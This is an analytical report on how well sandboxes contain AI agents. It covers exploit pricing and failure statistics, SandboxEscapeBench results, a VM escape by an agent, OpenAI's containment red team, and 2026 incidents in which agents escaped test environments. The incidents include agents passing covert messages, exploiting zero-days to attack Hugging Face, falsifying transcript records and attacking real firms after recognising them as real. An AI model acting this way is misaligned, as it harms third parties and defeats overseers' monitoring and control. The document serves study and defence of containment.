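An unclaimed prize is even harder to interpret. Anintent (2026), an anonymous blog, says that nobody claimed the $250,000 prize for escaping Microsoft's Hyper-V at Pwn2Own in 2026, and takes this as a sign of resilience. That may be right, but the teams may also have chosen targets they thought were easier. A contest doesn't show how many researchers studied a product for a month and gave up, or how many found a flaw and kept it to themselves.

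The rules also exclude some escape routes. kvmCTF covers flaws in KVM but not in QEMU, although an escape through either matters just as much to a customer. PwnEscape was in the kernel's network code, so it apparently would not have qualified either.

### The price of an exploit

Rewards can also be used to measure security. Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) proposed comparing products by their "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. Cryptographers already judge codes similarly, by estimating what an attacker would have to spend on the best known method.

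If a company offers a reward for an exploit and somebody supplies one, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price. The cost to break is therefore no higher than the reward, and perhaps much lower. Schechter argued that the company can claim a cost to break of at least the reward if it pays for every reported flaw, repairs each one and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. A company that doesn't know what to offer can start low and raise the reward over time. Researchers can't hold out for the highest price, because somebody else may report the flaw first.

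Gerke writes in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that Vercel held its contest in August 2026, with up to $1 million in prizes, and that the flaw behind PwnEscape dated from 2008. Vercel paid $50,000 for it. Only the memory leak worked on Vercel's own systems, so the payment is an upper bound on the cost of that leak, not of a complete takeover.

The actual cost may have been much lower. Clubic reports that the researchers said they needed three days and less than $700 of queries to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The $700 excludes the wages of the people who directed the search and checked the results, and whatever other contestants spent on unsuccessful searches.

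Lower bounds are less reliable, because a researcher doesn't know in advance whether a search will succeed. Someone who sees a 5% chance of winning $250,000 can expect $12,500 on average, and may not want to spend three months on it. So if nobody claims a reward, the cost to break may be below it. An unclaimed reward also doesn't show that there are no flaws. The Januscape flaw was about 14 years old when Google launched kvmCTF in June 2024, and it stayed in the code for almost two more years. Any months without a claim in that period were at most evidence that the flaw was expensive to find.

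Exploit prices are also poor data. Similar exploits would cost about the same in a market with many buyers and sellers, but Google paid five times as much for its KVM escape as Vercel did for PwnEscape. An engineer quoted by Cybernews thought PwnEscape would sell for $1 million on the underground market, but gave no evidence. Few such sales become public. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, had to infiltrate a Russian criminal market to observe its trade in attack tools.

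The sale price of an exploit may not reflect the cost of finding the flaw. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) discusses a Windows flaw that caused widespread trouble in the winter of 2005–2006. An exploit for it reportedly sold for only $4,000, but the sellers would supply anyone who paid, so that was the price of one copy.

Defenders also have to account for attackers reusing an exploit. In Schechter's example, a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can use the same exploit for ten or more thefts. An escape from a widely used hypervisor can work against thousands of hosts, so to protect any one customer's data, the hypervisor may have to cost much more to break than that data is worth.

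AI tools may quickly make old prices useless. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that the cost of scanning neglected code had fallen by an order of magnitude. If so, a $250,000 reward that attracted no reports in 2024 is weak evidence about attackers in 2026. Prices could later rise again if defenders use the same tools to fix most of the flaws that are cheap to find. Any estimate of the cost of breaking a sandbox therefore needs to include its date.

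### What zero successes can show

If *n* attacks have all failed, we can calculate an upper bound on the chance that another would succeed. Suppose each attack independently has the same probability *p* of success. The chance that all *n* fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, which is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After a hundred failed attempts, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 3%. Even a much smaller chance adds up over many attempts.

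| Failed attempts in the test | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance, at that bound, that 1,000 more attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

The last column is a worst case, since the true probability may be far below the upper bound, or zero. But the defender needs nearly 60,000 failed attacks to show by testing alone that there is at most a 5% chance that any of 1,000 attempts will succeed. No company can pay people for that many serious attempts. A company could run 60,000 automated attempts, but the calculation would apply only to attackers who behave like the automated tests.

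About 69,000 tests of the Multics hardware found no component failures, so the rule of three puts the chance of one below about 0.004% per test. That conclusion is sound for random failures, but it doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works. A user who knew the faulty sequence of instructions could bypass the access check every time.

### Attackers who learn

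The rule of three also assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker never changes. If ten teams of ten people make a hundred attempts, but the members of each team try the same ideas, there are only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 3%.

When attackers improve, even a long run of genuine failures can be misleading. Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.01% per attempt and doubles after every hundred attempts, because the attackers share what they learn. They have a 73% chance of failing 500 times in a row. After those failures, the rule would put the chance per attempt below 0.6%, which is correct for the attempts so far. But by the thousandth attempt the chance is about 5%, and attempts 901 to 1,000 are almost certain to include a success.

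The attack on Edge shows how such progress can stay hidden. It needed four flaws, so an attacker who had found three would have failed just as one who had found none would. kvmCTF makes some of this progress visible by paying for partial results. Google offers $10,000 for a limited ability to read the host's memory and $100,000 for the ability to write anywhere in it. A lack of claims for even these smaller rewards is better evidence of security than the lack of a full escape, though a researcher may keep a partial result secret in the hope of winning the $250,000 for a full escape.

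The people who win these contests build on earlier work. Thạch broke ESXi twice. Kim, who found Januscape, lists three earlier rewards from Google for Linux kernel exploits ($51,337, $81,337 and $71,337) and wins at Pwn2Own in 2025 and 2026. If Kim had tried and failed to break KVM in a 2024 test, that failure would have been weak evidence about what he could do two years later.

Defenders learn from attacks too, and may fix flaws faster than attackers find new ones. But each fix changes the system and might introduce a new flaw, so earlier failed attacks are evidence about the old version.

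### Using the overlap between two teams

Two teams that find flaws provide more information than one team that finds none, because we can compare their lists. A small overlap between the lists suggests that many flaws remain.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a sandbox, another finds 15, and 3 are on both lists. The second team found 3 of the first team's 20, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the flaws, the total is 15 / 0.15 = 100. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 3 = 32 different flaws, so 68 would remain undiscovered.

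The estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is only three flaws. If the overlap had happened to be two, the estimate would have been 150, and if it had been five, the estimate would have been 60. A 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 45 flaws to about 440. The teams can be fairly sure they have missed more than a dozen flaws, but they can't tell whether they have missed 20 or 400.

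Both teams also tend to find the easy flaws, and the interval doesn't account for this. Suppose the sandbox has 10 easy flaws, which each team has a 50% chance of finding, and 990 hard ones, which each team has a 1% chance of finding. Each team then finds about 15 flaws on average, and about 2.6 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 85, but there are 1,000.

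The formula can also give too high a total. If one team studies the network code and the other studies the file system, they will share few findings however few flaws there are. The formula also fails if the developers fix the first team's flaws before the second team starts, if the teams exchange notes, or if they disagree about what counts as the same flaw. If the teams share no findings, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

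Three or more teams would help reveal some of these problems, but if they use similar methods, they will all miss any flaw that needs a different one. The result is also a count of flaws, not of ways out of the sandbox, so we can't tell from it whether any of the remaining 68 would let code escape.

### Measuring effort instead of attempts

An "attempt" can mean anything from one command to a year of work, so a count of attempts is hard to compare with a real attacker's resources. Engineers measure reliability by how long a machine runs between failures. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) similarly proposed measuring security by the effort attackers spend between successful attacks.

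Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, tried this with students who attacked a computer system. They suggested that attackers rarely succeed in a first phase, while they are learning, succeed much more often in a second, while they use known methods, and rarely succeed in a third, when they have to invent new ones. In the second phase, the chance of success per hour of work was roughly constant, so the usual statistics of reliability may work for attackers who use known methods. Those statistics are of little use for attackers who invent new methods, which an escape from a good sandbox often requires.

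Even if the chance of escape is the same every hour, failed attacks put only a weak limit on it. If a team works for 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, without escaping, the 95% upper bound is 3 escapes per 2,000 hours. At that rate, an attacker who spends another 2,000 hours would have a 95% chance of escaping, and a state team of 20 people working for a year would find about 60 ways out. These figures are upper limits, not predictions, but the test can't rule them out.

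Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) gives a more balanced estimate for ordinary software failures. If a program has run for some period without failing, and we know little else about it, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about 50%. The same reasoning applies to attacks if they are alike. If *n* attacks have failed and every value of *p* seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next *n* will also fail is (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1), or just over half.

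Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software such as aircraft flight controls, where the target was less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test a program long enough to show that it meets the target. They considered other evidence, including the developers' past record, good working methods and mathematical proof, but concluded that none of it could show that software was this reliable, and that designers should avoid systems that need it to be.

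## How well do AI agents break out of sandboxes in tests?

Testing a sandbox is easier in some ways with AI agents than with people. Testers can repeat an attack as often as their budget allows, start each attempt from the same state, and afterwards read everything the agent did. The best-documented public test of this kind is SandboxEscapeBench. Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), released it in March 2026 and later revised it.

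### A container inside a virtual machine

The testers put the agent in a container inside a virtual machine. To succeed, the agent has to read a file that is in the virtual machine but outside the container. An agent that does this has escaped the container but is still confined to the virtual machine, so the test doesn't endanger real computers. The agent must submit the exact text of the file, so it can't pass by merely claiming to have escaped. This precaution was necessary because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, falsely claimed success in 87% of the failed runs the researchers checked.

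The agent has a command line, usually with root privileges inside the container, and a network connection, but no search tool. The testers tell it that it is in a container, that its goal is to escape and that it has permission to do so, but not how to do it. In each of the 18 tasks, the testers planted a known weakness in the orchestrator, the container runtime and engine, or the kernel. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, and two other experts' ratings were mostly within one level of the first expert's.

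| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 10 minutes | Container started in privileged mode |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Container that can see the host's processes |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | File descriptor that runc left open (2024) |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Flaw in an orchestrator's tool for copying files |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | Memory error in the kernel's network code |

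### The first results

Nine models each attempted every task five times. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and many attempts cost about $1.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best. On level 3, each escaped in 40% of its runs, with a 95% interval from 26% to 56%. Neither escaped on levels 4 or 5. Opus 4.5's overall rate was 49%, which implies that it escaped in all or nearly all of its 30 runs on levels 1 and 2. Most of the tasks on those two levels involve misconfigurations, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* warns that such mistakes arise easily in developers' tools and hastily built prototypes.

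The zero success rates on levels 4 and 5 are weaker evidence of security than they look. Each model had only 25 runs at those levels, so even if all the runs were alike, the true success rate could be as high as 11%. A model may also fail because it doesn't try. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it stopped working before its budget ran out. It often refused to continue without further authorisation. These failures don't show that the container would stop a model that kept going.

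### The revision

Several stronger models appeared within two months, and Marchand and colleagues tested them with 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in at least one of five runs. The table's rates for the newer models come from the paper's counts of failed runs, out of 90 runs per model.

| Model | Tokens per run | Runs that escaped |
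|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

The revised paper compares Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, but elsewhere gives Opus 4.5's success rate as 49% without explaining the difference. The 56% may be the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, since 10 of 18 is 56%. If so, 56% is the right figure to compare with Mythos Preview's 100%, and 49% is the one to compare with 84%.

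The newer models were more capable and also had far more tokens, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from each. Marchand and colleagues didn't report a run of the older models at the larger budget, which would have separated the two effects.

### How escape rates grow with the budget

In the first set of results, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points:

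success rate ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(tokens)

If *b* were 15 percentage points (an invented figure), raising the budget from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens would add 15 × log₁₀(40), or about 24 points, without changing the model. That is more than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the table.

The cost probably rises because, as with fuzzing, some weaknesses take far more work than others. This should give defenders little reassurance, because the starting price was only about $1. At the same price per token, a run with 40 times the budget would cost about $40. The strongest models cost more than that, but still very little compared with bug bounty rewards for escapes.

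The formula describes an average over many weaknesses and may not fit any one of them. In one task, the container had a privilege that let it read any file on the host, and successful runs all used a similar number of tokens. An agent that stopped short of that number failed, however often it tried. In another task, where the container could see the host's processes, the amount of work before success varied widely, so luck seems to have mattered more. Repeated short attempts work well in that case. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, five attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success.

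Limiting the length of each run therefore gives little protection if the agent can start again. As Marchand and colleagues point out, a tester who sees no escapes at one budget can't conclude much about larger budgets.

The agents use some of their tokens to find the sandbox's weakness. When the testers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness was present, both did much better with budgets below 100,000 tokens. With larger budgets, the hint made little difference to GPT-5 but roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks. An attacker who already knows how a company configures its sandboxes may therefore need less computation than the benchmark results suggest.

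### Agents that crashed their own sandbox

At the larger budget, success on the harder tasks stopped rising as the models used more tokens. The models may not have reached their limit, because many of them had broken the sandbox while trying to escape it. An exploit that corrupts the kernel's memory, for example, can easily crash the machine instead of taking it over.

The sandbox stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Usually only the container or the software running it failed, but in some runs the whole virtual machine did. The median crash came 11% of the way through the run, so the agents usually spent most of the run in a sandbox that no longer worked.

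Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure, reasoning that in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. This is reasonable where somebody investigates every crash, but many systems restart a failed container automatically. On such systems, the agent may lose only one attempt, and the 84% for Mythos Preview could understate how often it would eventually get out.

### Four unintended ways out

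While building the benchmark, the testers found four cases in which a model had escaped by a route they hadn't planned.

Two of these went through the virtual machine's remote login. The tool that created the machine had left a well-known default password in place, and one model guessed it. Another model used a default login key that anyone can download. Both relied on misconfigurations rather than flaws in the container's isolation.

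The other two involved old kernels with more than one published flaw. In one, a task about the kernel's network code, a model instead used an easier flaw in eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. In the other, a task about eBPF, Opus 4.5 used Dirty COW, a 2016 flaw in how the kernel handles copies of memory.

None of the four routes led out of the virtual machine, and the testers closed them all. But the testers were security specialists building a sandbox specifically to study escapes, and they still left a default login open twice. They found these mistakes by reading what the agents had done, which an operator who records only successes and failures could not have done.

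### What the benchmark leaves out

Mythos Preview earned its perfect score on containers in which the testers had put publicly known weaknesses, so the score does not show that it can escape every container. A model may have read about those weaknesses in training. AISI reported that every escape in the first set of results used an already disclosed vulnerability. A fully updated, carefully configured container would have none of these 18 weaknesses, so an agent would have to find another one.

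Marchand and colleagues exclude zero-days from the benchmark because a fixed list of known flaws makes models easier to compare. They also exclude escapes through the hypervisor, leaks through the hardware and attempts to persuade the people running the test. Nobody monitors the agent while it works, so it doesn't need to avoid detection. These omissions mostly make the test easier than escaping a well-defended system. But the agents were simple, without web search or a lasting memory, and better-equipped ones might do better.

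AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own tests. Mythos Preview has solved every task in the public set, so testers can no longer distinguish strong models by which of those tasks they solve.

### An agent against a virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench relies on a virtual machine to hold agents that escape their containers. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack on that kind of boundary. GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, attacked an ordinary virtual machine, using QEMU and KVM, on the writer's own Linux computer. The goal was to read a file on the host.

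After about an hour the host crashed. The agent had found that the kernel was vulnerable to Januscape, the 16-year-old KVM flaw, and had written its own exploit. The writer counts this as an escape, although the agent never read the file.

The writer then installed the distribution's latest kernel and let the agent try again. This time the agent escaped by combining two flaws in libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to the network. One flaw was on the CVE list, but the distribution, an older version of Debian, hadn't delivered the fix. The library's developers had fixed the other without identifying it as a security problem.

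For the last attempt, the writer built the newest QEMU and libslirp from source and left out every feature the machine didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, gave up on several approaches and then escaped by combining four flaws: one in QEMU, one in libslirp and two in the KVM code that manages a guest's memory. Three were zero-days. The kernel's developers had already fixed the fourth, but the fix hadn't reached Debian because nobody had recognised it as a security fix.

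This goes well beyond the first SandboxEscapeBench results, since the agent found new flaws and got past a hypervisor. But the test covered one model on one machine, so it shows that such an escape is possible, but not how often one would succeed. The host was also easier to attack than a well-run cloud server. It used an old distribution, and the writer had switched off its protections against processor flaws, though the agent couldn't build a reliable attack on those flaws. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, so that a crash of the guest wouldn't end the test. This made cheating possible, but the writer accepted the risk because people could check the final exploit for it.

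The same agent also attacked Firecracker and crashed the host through kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in the main source, but it did not escape. The writer calls Firecracker an obviously harder target but says the agent might have succeeded with more time. Two months later, PwnEscape escaped from a Firecracker guest into the host, though only on a loosely configured machine.

### OpenAI's containment red team

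OpenAI ran a much larger test on its own systems after a model in training used a DNS misconfiguration to gain limited internet access on 20 September 2026. OpenAI paused its most advanced training, had teams of agents attack its containment, and resumed training on 1 October. Its paper *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the defences and the attack.

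According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, OpenAI's layered defences include restricted containers, microVMs, network filters, identity checks and a system that stops a run when it detects dangerous activity. The models use an "offline world" of stored web pages instead of the internet.

The agents were told to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that they worked in cooperating teams on isolated copies of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI used some of its most capable models and gave them the systems' source code, configuration, and documents describing possible vulnerabilities. This made the test harder for the defences, because a real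 attacker would first have to work out much of that information.

Some tests began by assuming that the inner layers of defence had failed. OpenAI assumed that an agent had left its sandbox, got past the monitors and taken full control of the host, then tested whether it could still reach the internet. Testing each layer this way is sensible because, if the inner layers usually hold, ordinary attacks rarely reach the outer ones and so rarely show whether they work.

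The whole exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. Even 200 billion would pay for 2,000 runs at SandboxEscapeBench's larger budget.

### What the red team found

The agents escaped from virtual machines. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has been disclosing flaws in several microVM projects, so agents may be able to escape from other microVMs even though the attack on Firecracker failed in August. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has fixed flaws in several virtual machines since the test.

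The agents also found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI had kept the training systems connected to some services for measurements, logs and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since installed fixes, tightened the network rules and told the makers of the software. Permitted services were again a weakness, even though OpenAI had deliberately cut the number of connections.

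One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. An attacker could run code on systems that use Brotli, including those with popular web software such as Node.js, by sending them malicious data. The Indian Express's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a vulnerability, but hadn't released a new version. Two of the flaws in the Trail of Bits test had a similar history. An operator who installs every published security update is still exposed to flaws like these, and an agent can find them by comparing the installed version with the latest source.

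Agents in separate microVMs also exchanged secrets through covert channels, for example by timing a shared processor cache. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a method in most of these tests, and most of the channels were slow. The results therefore show that agents can use such channels, but are weaker evidence that agents would find them unprompted.

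OpenAI's main reassurance, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), is that the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". They did find routes, but OpenAI claims these were hard to use or that the monitors would have noticed. The reassurance therefore depends on both the sandbox and the monitoring. If the monitoring fails, the red team's results are much weaker evidence that an agent would stay inside.

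How easily a model can escape a sandbox also depends on the model. A route that is too difficult for this year's models may be easy for next year's, and a company that trains stronger models has to expect this. OpenAI seems to accept this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the red-teaming is now continuous and that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company has also made such tests part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training may go ahead.

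### What outsiders checked

Brotli's developers released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw, so that finding doesn't rely only on OpenAI's account. For the virtual-machine escapes, the makers of the affected software can confirm the flaws that OpenAI reported to them. OpenAI also had little reason to invent findings that embarrassed it.

By contrast, its claim about concealable routes to the internet favours OpenAI and rests on the company's own account. An outsider would need access to OpenAI's systems and monitors to check it.

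Two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, did have some access earlier in 2026, in a separate pilot review. The Indian Express reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, the kind of failure that would undermine the October claim. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

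## How did AI agents get out of real test environments in 2026?

Earlier in 2026, agents left several test environments, and some of them attacked real companies. Unlike OpenAI's red-team agents, they had not been told to break out. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, between 11 and 13 July.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of the main events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what the agents did and why. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI ruled out assessing how well its safeguards worked, so the evidence about individual controls comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI had the security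 company CrowdStrike check its key findings.

### OpenAI's test environment

Each agent worked in its own container, which OpenAI intended to isolate the agent's code from the host machine. Separate network controls blocked direct connections to the internet. OpenAI also intended agents in different runs to have no contact with each other, and a monitoring tool checked for signs of an attack.

The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let the containers contact Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. Some runs could also read web pages through a central web cache. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" and said package installation was the only network access. But Artifactory accepted requests from the agents and could contact the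 internet, so the isolation depended on Artifactory's own security.

### The first way out, in May

On 8 May an agent needed files on Google Drive for a training task but couldn't open them. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, wrote a note into Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them.

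This breach of the isolation between agents didn't require a software flaw. OpenAI had given the agents a shared Artifactory credential, which they used to write notes as well as to fetch packages. This made Artifactory a covert channel between them.

On 26 May, agents gained internet access by exploiting a server-side request forgery flaw in Artifactory, which let them make the server send requests on their behalf. The block on direct connections still worked, but it did not stop these indirect requests.

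The same day, agents also got out through the web cache, which was a permitted service. They found valid access tokens belonging to six Hugging Face users exposed on the public web, used them to write to Hugging Face through the cache, and set up a relay there for further requests. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode with the July intrusion.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the security incident in July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

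### Two alerts and a repair

On 26 June agents exploited a zero-day in how Artifactory renewed credentials. Starting from the shared credential, they obtained an administrator's credential and later ran their own commands on the server.

The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about a port sweep, a search for network services that accept connections. Staff traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents write exploits for known vulnerabilities. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network, but advised that the run could continue. The alert may have been easier to dismiss because a test of hacking ability is expected to produce activity that looks like hacking.

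The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. By 6 July they had built a replacement, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed path and told JFrog about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new server came online, agents used it to open a public website. The responders had closed the route to administrator access, but agents could still make Artifactory send requests to the internet. Repairing the known flaws had not been enough, as in the case that Anderson's panel described in 1972.

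### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July an agent escaped its container and gained root access to the virtual machine that held it. A second agent independently did the same that night. OpenAI doesn't name the flaw. The second agent then tried to contact the internet directly, but network controls blocked it. It got around the block through Artifactory, the package service. OpenAI's report describes no escape from the virtual machine itself that week.

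Isolation between the agents also failed again. The rebuild had erased the old message board, but the new server let agents create directories without logging in, and they wrote messages in the directory names. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents shared credentials, tools and working exploits, so one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds, and their attempts were far from independent.

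Agents also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the customer had left open an access point that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes. The agents gained root access in the customer's container and attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios that the platform "was not compromised in any way", and OpenAI's report agrees.

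Modal's isolation therefore apparently held, but this is weak evidence of its strength. The agents already had root access and an internet connection inside the container, so they may have had little reason to try to leave it.

At Hugging Face, agents first used credentials that the site's users had exposed publicly. On 11 July they exploited a zero-day in the handling of uploaded data files to read secrets from the company's servers, and then a second zero-day to run commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one worker to gaining administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

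No control at OpenAI stopped the attack by design. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them unexpectedly, since so many were unlikely to run out of budget together. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

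### Detection on 19 July

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its next alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access. The alert was about unusual use of Artifactory accounts inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face.

On 13 July, agents used another zero-day to steal the key Artifactory used to sign its credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

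The same day, agents escaped from one of Artifactory's own containers through CVE-2026-53362, an already public flaw in the Linux kernel. They adapted an existing exploit to the machine they were on. According to SecurityWeek, this escape was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. A fully updated kernel would presumably have stopped this exploit, but no update could have stopped the Artifactory zero-days.

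The agents kept running after the alert. They had read 956 stored secrets by 14:43 and gained root access to the underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

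OpenAI used monitors that read the models' written reasoning elsewhere, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had used this incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so the claim doesn't show how well they would have caught an unfamiliar attack.

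Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had falsified records of what a command had done or returned in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says no falsification it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps more than one set of logs, but they give different impressions of how reliable the records are.

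### Why so many agents kept trying

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. In an experiment, OpenAI found that the product version's software and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI designed that experiment after the incident, so it's less certain that the reduction would have been as large in July.

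OpenAI supplied a very large search budget for the ExploitGym runs, which involved tens of thousands of agents, many working for several days. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find and join the message board.

Many agents also had tasks they probably couldn't complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

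Some of the 198 may simply have been very hard. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That is more than the 22% that went unsolved, perhaps because some models got correct answers in other ways.

The sources disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't do this, so the agents attacked Hugging Face to get past a check that didn't exist. Someone who modeled threats by what an attacker would gain from an escape would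 have missed this attack.

Earlier containment failures may have made the agents more persistent. The internal research model behind most of the attack was trained while the first Artifactory leak was open. OpenAI found that the model tried to probe the surrounding systems more often during part of that training, and that some successful attempts earned rewards. Leaving a leak open during training can therefore teach a model to look for others.

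### Evaluations with the internet left on

In other cases, the agents got out without breaking the sandbox. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during six runs, the earliest in April.

The evaluations took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The access was a misconfiguration, but the result was still an escape.

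In four of the six runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

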